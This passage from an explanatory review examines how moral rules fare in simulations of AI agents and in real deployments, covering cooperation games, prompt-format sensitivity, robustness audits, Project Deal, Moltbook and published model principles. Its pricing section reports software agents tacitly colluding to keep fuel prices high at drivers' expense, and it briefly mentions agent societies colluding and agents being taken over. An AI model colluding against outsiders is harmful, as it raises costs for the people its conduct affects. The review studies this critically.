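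The deontological norm carried over well, and the model hardly ever defected against a cooperator in any of the games. The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time, whatever the payoffs. This raised the total payoff, as intended, in most of the games but lowered it in Defective Coordination. The model had apparently learned to cooperate rather than to maximize the total.

The deontological rule faced an easier test than the utilitarian one, however. It refers only to the partner's last move, so it requires the same behaviour in every game, while a utilitarian has to add up the payoffs again for each new game. A norm can also carry over into a game where it does harm. Suppose each player gets 4 if both defect, 1 if both cooperate, and nothing if their moves differ. An agent that refuses to defect against a cooperator then helps to keep both players at 1.

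The utilitarian model broke the deontological norm as rarely as the deontological model did, because an agent that always cooperates never betrays anyone. Unlike the utilitarian model, the deontological model mostly defected against defectors, roughly like tit-for-tat. The team's simpler deontological learners in 2023 had instead cooperated with everyone.

Some of what the models learned was tied to the names of the moves. Their behaviour changed when Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2" after training. The tests with new names are better evidence of a general principle, but cooperation still had the lower number, so a model that always chose the lower-numbered move would cooperate constantly, as the utilitarian model did.

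### Unfamiliar partners

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of the Concordia Contest, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. Entrants had to design an agent without knowing whom it would meet. All agents ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters. The 25 teams that submitted a final agent competed by writing the code around the model, which could, for example, manage memory or do calculations.

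The agents acted out five kinds of situation in text. Friends chose a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants played games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Teams could practise on public versions, and the organisers then scored their agents on 14 new scenarios with different settings and partners.

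In "resident" scenarios, copies of the entrant's agent formed the majority and the organisers' agents the minority. In "visitor" scenarios, the entrant's agent was in the minority and had to fit in with an established group. The resident scenarios test something similar to Axelrod's question of whether newcomers can exploit a group that has settled on a rule, although no agent in the contest reproduced or died.

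The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents did clearly better than a standard "rational agent" baseline. Results varied widely between scenarios, and in one the average approached 0.9.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to need. Agents did worst where they had to persuade others, follow conventions, negotiate, coordinate or discourage antisocial behaviour. Each of these demands lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The difficulty with antisocial behaviour matters for reciprocal rules, which work only if agents respond to wrongdoing. An agent can do that with a single move in the prisoner's dilemma, but in a strike it has to notice who is still working and persuade others to do something about it.

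The rankings also depended on the partners. When the top five entries and the baseline agent played one another, the entry previously ranked fourth won. The previous leader came last under the same rating system, though it came fourth under other ways of counting.

Several teams reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios, so their agents may have been fitted too closely to those. The model was also small and sometimes produced irrelevant text, so 0.426 is a poor estimate of what current models can do. The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent benefited from cooperating. This limits the scores' use for comparing moral rules, because they provide little evidence of what an agent would do when following its principles left it worse off.

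### Matching people in total but not one by one

Many researchers also want to know whether simulated agents behave as people would. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had language models repeat an earlier experiment with human players. Players had four neighbours each on a grid of 625, and between 2 and 16 in an uneven network of 604. In each round, every player chose either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. Mutual cooperation paid 7 per neighbour, defecting against a cooperator paid 10, and facing a defector paid nothing. This is a borderline prisoner's dilemma, because a player facing a defector gains nothing by defecting rather than cooperating.

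The researchers tried nine models on the grid and chose Meta's Llama 4 because its cooperation best matched the human data. The table shows the average percentage of rounds in which players cooperated, with the standard deviation across individuals in brackets. In the reshuffled versions, neighbours changed every round.

| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8 (17.0) | 29.1 (6.9) |
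| Uneven | 40.5 (15.8) | 31.4 (14.8) |
| Grid, reshuffled | 29.2 (20.9) | 23.8 (4.7) |
| Uneven, reshuffled | 32.2 (20.9) | 36.1 (8.9) |

Cooperation among the agents followed the same overall course as in the human experiment, falling early and then stabilizing. Like people, the agents cooperated about equally on both fixed networks, but their average cooperation on those networks was about a fifth lower than the human average.

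The match was much worse for individuals. People ranged from habitual defectors to frequent cooperators, while the agents were usually much more alike. As a benchmark, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues simulated identical players who cooperated at random at the average human rate. In two of the four conditions, these random players came closer to the human spread than the Llama agents did.

The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. On the fixed grid, agents and people who had just defected reacted in opposite ways to cooperative neighbours. Among those who had just cooperated, the agents' chance of cooperating again typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points.

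A matching total is weak evidence because many different populations can produce it. Suppose two towns both have a cooperation rate of 40%. In the first, 40% of people always cooperate and the rest always defect. In the second, everyone cooperates at random 40% of the time. If people can then refuse to deal with anyone who defected in the previous round, cooperators in the first town soon deal only with one another. In the second town, a person who cooperated last time is still 60% likely to defect, so refusing past defectors does not help. A researcher who had matched only the total could not predict which outcome would occur.

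Choosing the best of nine models makes a match even less impressive. If each model's average cooperation rate were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, at least one would be within 8 points of the human rate about four times in five. The similarity between how the agents' and humans' cooperation changed over time is harder to explain by luck, but it can also improve for the wrong reasons. When the researchers replaced 60% of the agents on the grid with players who chose at random whether to cooperate, the typical gap between simulated and human cooperation fell from 9.8 points to 4.9. This happened because the Llama agents had cooperated too little, and the random players, who cooperate half the time, raised the average.

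In a study of reciprocity, how players respond to one another matters more than how much they cooperate overall, because a reciprocal rule is a rule about how to respond. The comparison covers only one human experiment and a few open-weight models, so a newer model might do better. It would have to match people on both measures.

### Rebuilding a classic model

Simulations without language models can also give different results when someone rebuilds them. In 1986, Axelrod published a model of how a norm against defecting might become established. Each of its 20 agents has a level of boldness, which affects how readily it defects, and a level of vengefulness, which is its chance of punishing a defection it sees. When an agent defects, it gains 3 points and every other agent loses 1. If it is punished, it loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. Successful agents have more offspring, with occasional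 mutations.

Punishing is a social dilemma, because the punisher alone bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit. Axelrod's remedy was a "metanorm", under which agents also punish those who fail to punish. In five runs of 100 generations with the metanorm, the norm became established.

Galán and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and found this result unreliable. They could get the opposite outcome by running it longer, changing its parameters slightly, or changing arbitrary details such as how success translates into offspring. The length of the run probably matters because vengefulness can decline by chance while nobody defects, as the refusal clauses can in Chassang's economy.

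Despite this finding, Axelrod's runs showed that a metanorm can establish a norm, but they were too few and too short to show that the norm usually lasts. Mathematical analysis can help because it can identify where a population will eventually settle, even if a simulation would take very long to get there.

### The same instructions in a different layout

Language models add a source of error that Axelrod's model did not have. Rephrasing or rearranging an instruction can change a model's behaviour even when a reader would see no change in meaning. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They told each copy that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff, and they wrote this description as plain prose, a descriptive list or a table. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of moves with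 the plain prose and 23.0% with the descriptive list.

They also varied how the prompt described the game (neutrally, in moral terms or in terms of risk) and how it presented past moves. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation that each change produced, in percentage points, over 30 runs per version:

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
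| Layout of the agent's description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Presentation of past moves | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Both of Gemini's smaller figures could be due to chance, as could the last figures for Claude and DeepSeek. For GPT-5.2, the layout of the agent's description mattered about four times as much as whether the game was described in moral, neutral or risk-related language. A study that describes each moral type in only one way therefore cannot separate the effect of the principle from the effect of its presentation.

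The format of the prompt can matter more when a model plays another model than when it plays a fixed program. When GPT-5.2 played fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, switching from plain prose to the descriptive list changed its cooperation by an average of 27 points, compared with 75 when it played a copy of itself. A slight leaning towards defection may have set off retaliation between the copies. Playing another model also increased the effect of format for Claude and Gemini but reduced it for DeepSeek.

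*Bias Cascade* (2026) found that how well a simulation reproduced known social effects depended on the choice of model and the wording of the prompt. Using 1.5 or 2 times as many agents made no significant difference.

### Robustness audits

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) proposed in an earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, that researchers systematically vary the parts of a simulation before drawing conclusions from it. For simulations of moral rules, the most important parts to vary seem to be prompt wording, model version, random seeds, payoffs and population mix. Wording and model version both affected results in the experiments with prompt layouts. The other three have changed results too. Reruns of Axelrod's second tournament did not always have the same winner, increasing the loot destroyed more Sugarscape societies, and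 selfish learners cooperated more among equality agents than among utilitarians.

A random seed is the number that determines a program's chance events, so changing it amounts to running the simulation again. Results from a small number of runs can be misleading. The moral evolution study by Zhou and colleagues used four runs for most settings. If a moral type's true survival rate were 60%, the typical error in an estimate from four runs would be about 24 percentage points. It would be about 9 points with 30 runs and 5 with 100.

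A result does not have to survive every change. Ye and colleagues distinguish changes that matter to the claim from those that should not. If reciprocity succeeds only when partners meet often, that tells us when reciprocity works, but if it succeeds only when the prompt uses a bulleted list, the result probably reflects the prompt. A change of model can be either kind. If a result disappears under a different model, that narrows a claim about one model but may refute a claim about language models in general.

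An obvious objection is that these checks require too many runs. Testing every combination of three wordings, four models, five sets of payoffs and five population mixes, with 30 seeds each, would take 9,000 runs. Changing one factor at a time from a single starting point would take only 420, but it could miss a wording effect that appears in just one model. Ye and colleagues suggest matching the amount of checking to the claim. A simulation used to propose a hypothesis needs the least, one used to explain an outcome needs more, and one used to recommend a policy needs the most. They also ask researchers to report which checks they left out.

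Another objection is that language models are not people, even after an audit, so their simulations should be used only to suggest hypotheses. Ye and colleagues reply that researchers already use these simulations to evaluate policies, and that results which survive an audit deserve more weight than those that do not, even if human evidence is stronger. The mismatch between Llama 4 and the human players supports the objection when the question is about people. The objection has much less force when the question is about AI agents, because researchers are then studying the agents themselves instead of using them as substitutes for people.

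### What simulations are still good for

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that societies of AI agents deserve study in their own right, because a group can develop biases or collude even if each agent seems harmless alone. In a simulation, researchers can adjust how much freedom agents have or how often a platform audits them, and look for harm before anyone deploys the system. Lee and colleagues also warn that causes are hard to trace in a very elaborate society, and that rules which work for a few agents may fail among many.

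Simulations are particularly useful for finding mechanisms, because a researcher can remove one part and see what changes. Hughes and colleagues, for example, delayed the penalties for guilt and envy and found that immediate feedback seemed to matter. A result like this shows that a mechanism can produce an outcome, but not that it does so in people.

Mechanisms are harder to isolate in a language model because the same behaviour can come from different internal processes, as Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*. They identified patterns of activity inside Llama 3.3 that corresponded to traits such as risk-taking, then strengthened those patterns directly. This often changed behaviour more effectively than a simple instruction to adopt the trait, though the advantage was smaller when the prompts were more elaborate.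 Researchers might use the method to give an agent a moral disposition that depends less on the wording of a prompt.

Researchers would still need a game that reveals the disposition. Fan and colleagues tested altruism by offering agents a share of 100 tokens. If an agent rejected the offer, both sides got nothing. An altruist offered 10 tokens would accept because both sides gain, but an egoist would also accept to get the 10 tokens. Letting the agent decide how much to give away would distinguish the two.

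Simulations can also show which assumptions need evidence, as D'Arms and colleagues did by changing who could choose their partners in Skyrms's bargaining model. They can produce counterexamples too, which need the least checking. If Borah's runs with GPT-4o-mini are sound, a model can share fairly among equals but fail to do so when it has power over others, and this remains true however other models behave.

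## What AI systems in real use show

The best field evidence on how automated agents treat one another comes from software that sets prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. The programs learn from past prices and sales and are meant to raise their owner's profit. There is no direct evidence that anyone designed them to cooperate with rival stations.

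Stations do not announce adopting the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster responses to competitors. About a fifth of stations showed at least two of four such changes within four weeks, mostly around mid-2017. Because adopters might have differed from other stations in other ways, such as having better managers, the researchers used the adoption rate across each station's brand to predict whether the station would adopt.

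Adopting the pricing software raised stations' profit margins by about 15%, according to a summary by Clark and Ershov (2023), also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Stations with no local competitor did not benefit. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. If a station earns 8 cents a litre, a 40% increase adds about 3 cents to the price. If the software had only forecast demand better, it should have helped stations without competitors too, so the pattern suggests that it weakened competition.

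After every station in a market had adopted, each was more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own. This resembles the retaliation in tit-for-tat, and its speed matters. Suppose two stations sell 10,000 litres a day between them at a margin of 12 or 9 cents a litre, and drivers always choose the cheaper one:

| Margins | Station A earns | Station B earns | Drivers pay above cost |
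|---|---|---|---|
| Both 12 cents | €600 | €600 | €1,200 |
| A 9 cents, B 12 cents | €900 | €0 | €900 |
| Both 9 cents | €450 | €450 | €900 |

If B takes a day to respond to A's price cut, A gains €300, and canceling that gain takes two days of low prices. If B responds within an hour, A gains only €12.50, and two hours of low prices are enough to cancel it.

### Cooperation at someone else's expense

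The stations are in a prisoner's dilemma in which charging the high price is the cooperative move. Mutual cooperation does well on all the usual measures, because it gives the stations the highest combined earnings, equal shares and the best result for the worse-off station. But drivers, who are not players in this game, pay €300 a day more.

Several of the simulated moral rules would lead to the same outcome. The Kantian agents of Bharadwaj and colleagues would compare €600 each with €450 each and choose the high price. Utilitarian agents that counted only the two stations would also choose it. If they also counted drivers, the total would be the same at either price, because every extra euro for a station comes from a driver. They would then have a reason to prefer the low price only if the high one deterred worthwhile journeys, or if a euro mattered more to drivers than to station owners.

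Pricing software can lower prices as well as raise them. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that online sellers cut their prices by about 17% when they began using automatic repricing tools, and market prices fell by about 10%. The companies that make these tools have since developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price, at the risk of losing sales, to invite competitors to cooperate by raising theirs. This seems to work. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, resetting eventually raised prices by 11.4%, though such price cycles were still fairly rare.

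Cooperation among sellers can benefit buyers. Amazon's sellers set prices and also bid for prominent places in search results. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) found evidence that prices might be lower when algorithms handle both tasks. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* explains that the algorithms together lower advertising bids, which reduces sellers' costs. Prices fall where shoppers compare few products and rise where they compare many.

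### Agents that trade and post for people

Language-model agents have also begun to trade for people. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in December 2025 in which 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted, and each had a budget of $100. The agents then posted offers and haggled without further human involvement. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the owners exchanged the goods.

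Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but only one run led to real exchanges. All the agents in that run used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In two of the other runs, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12.

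People with weaker agents did not seem to notice. They rated their deals as fair as others rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in three. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered. The weaker agents traded only in runs where no goods changed hands, although participants did not know at the time which run was real.

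Some participants asked their agents to be friendly, and others told them to bargain hard. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or, after Anthropic controlled for higher asking prices, on the price. In simulations, by contrast, a single sentence in the prompt can greatly change an agent's choices. The market could have been too small to reveal a modest effect, but the choice of model clearly mattered more than the negotiating style.

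Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace is a simulation with invented customers and businesses, though it is sometimes mentioned alongside projects that put AI systems to real use. It can show how agents might fail in a market, but no real buyer gains or loses anything.

Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a much larger setting with lower stakes. It is a discussion site like Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote. By 2 February it had reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) later put registered agents at over two million. Early reports suggested that the site did little to check whether an agent or a person ran an account. Press reports cited in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) also described a security lapse that left agents open to takeover by outsiders.

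*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of these agents for a month. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their later posts drifted away from the personalities they had declared. They picked up the norms of each community and objected when others broke them. Hostile posts led to more conflict in the replies, but agents rarely escalated personal quarrels and usually stopped responding.

Attention on the site was extremely unequal. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. But upvotes are a poor measure of welfare, and it is unclear what the agents' owners gained from them.

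### The principles developers publish

The companies that build these models publish the principles they want the models to follow, and none of these documents adopts a single moral theory. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, organises its guidance around five values, which do not include equality or reciprocity. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the other four are honesty and transparency, care, harm minimization, and human agency.

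Parts of OpenAI's Model Spec resemble rules from the simulations. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes minimizing harm as both respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for foreseeable consequences. The first is a deontological constraint, and the second requires some of the same reasoning as utilitarianism. But a model must also follow a chain of command, in which OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct applications within those limits, and users direct the work within what OpenAI and developers allow.

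OpenAI chooses not to give its models a utilitarian aim. It says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that it does not want models to pursue it autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey based on what OpenAI thought was good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the October revision left the absolute prohibitions unchanged and added a section on supporting human oversight, correction and shutdown. If a model thinks a user is making a mistake, it should say so but leave the decision to the user. Mowshowitz describes the Spec's principles as deontological and contrasts them with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue.

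Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's own judgment, but it also contains a short list of things Claude must never do. It asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the current period of AI development. The two companies combine similar elements in different proportions. Almost none of the simulated agents had a comparable duty to accept correction, so the simulations provide little evidence about how such a duty affects a society.

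These documents do not settle what an agent should do for a petrol station. Faithfulness to the owner's intent favours higher profits, while care for the people affected favours drivers. A rule against breaking the law might not help, because Clark and Ershov explain that most countries' competition laws did not prohibit software from learning to keep prices high without communication between companies. The agent would have to weigh the owner's wishes against the drivers' interests, and it could not work out how to do so from the names of the five values.

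### Toy conditions and real ones

The conditions under which these systems operate differ from those in most simulations:

| Condition | Typical simulation | Systems in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Exact numbers | Owners' wishes, often known only roughly |
| Other agents' types | Often visible | Usually hidden |
| Repeated meetings | Set by the experimenter | Constant for petrol stations, apparently rare on Moltbook |
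| Leaving | Often impossible | Easy online, harder for a driver with few stations nearby |
| Copying | Successful agents multiply | People and companies choose which systems to use |
| Outsiders | Usually none | Customers and the wider public |
| Rules | Set by the experimenter | Set by developers, platforms, owners and governments |

Uncertain payoffs weaken the results for utilitarian agents most. The agents in Sugarscape could calculate how each move would affect their neighbours. In Project Deal, agents learned what their owners wanted from interviews that lasted less than ten minutes, and one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. An agent that tried to maximise the combined benefit of a sale would have to guess how much both the buyer and the seller would gain, while an agent that followed a rule against lying about an item's condition would not need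 to estimate anyone's payoff.

Hidden types weaken Chassang's results, which rely on readable constitutions, but make Alger and Weibull's theorem more relevant because it assumes hidden preferences. Reciprocity can still work if conduct is visible. For example, Germany's price-disclosure rules let a fuel station's software detect a competitor's price cut without knowing anything about the program behind it.

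Neighbouring petrol stations interact every day, and their behaviour supports Axelrod's finding that retaliation can sustain cooperation between lasting partners. His results apply less well to Moltbook. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the site may only superficially imitate human interaction, without sustained exchange. If so, an agent has little reason to care how another will treat it next time, and any cooperation would have to depend on reputation or the agents' own dispositions.

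Results that rely on fines are less relevant where agents can leave. Agents in Harvest fined those who took too much partly because they could not leave. Moltbook agents could stop replying. The option to leave strengthens the case for partner choice as a way to encourage good behaviour. The petrol study fits this, since margins in small markets did not rise while even one station lacked the software, perhaps because drivers could go there. Owners can also take back control from their agents. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) found in a laboratory experiment that collusion weakened when people could choose whether to use a pricing algorithm and could override it.

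Project Deal casts doubt on the replicator dynamics as a model of how agents spread, because people who could not tell that they had a worse agent would have had little reason to replace it. Selection is probably stronger for pricing software, because companies can measure its effect on profit. Ideas may also spread between agents without the agents copying themselves. Chassang says this seems to have happened in a 2026 security incident involving AI agents, which is closer to simulations where agents imitate one another's strategies than to those where they inherit them.

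Any ranking of moral rules by how much cooperation they produce is less reliable when outsiders are affected, since the colluding petrol stations would rank highest. The stations made more profit by charging outsiders more, which supports Chassang's premise that competition need not reward agents for helping people outside the game. Moral wording may not protect outsiders very well either, since it had the least effect in Backmann and colleagues' privacy story.

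In real systems, several parties share control over the rules, which weakens results that depend on giving every agent one fixed principle. Lee and colleagues argue that when trading algorithms follow pre-programmed strategies, the members of the society are the firms that run them, because the firms make the important choices. Software suppliers also have influence. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which one design raised prices more than any other. It offered sellers a coordinating strategy they could adopt with one click, together with a nudge to avoid price wars. Access to advice from a language model had no significant effect by itself.

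The uniform population that Bharadwaj and colleagues assume becomes realistic if one supplier serves every seller in a market. Clark and Ershov warn that such a supplier could coordinate its customers' prices. US plaintiffs made a similar allegation about the rental software company RealPage. Secretariat's *Algorithmic Pricing, Antitrust Risk, and the Role of Economic Analysis* (2026) reports that RealPage has since settled with the US government, and that California and New York have passed laws on algorithmic pricing.

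Governments could use simulations to enforce such rules. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before companies use them, and flag any that keep prices high by retaliating against price cuts. The test would flag tit-for-tat because it retaliates in this way.
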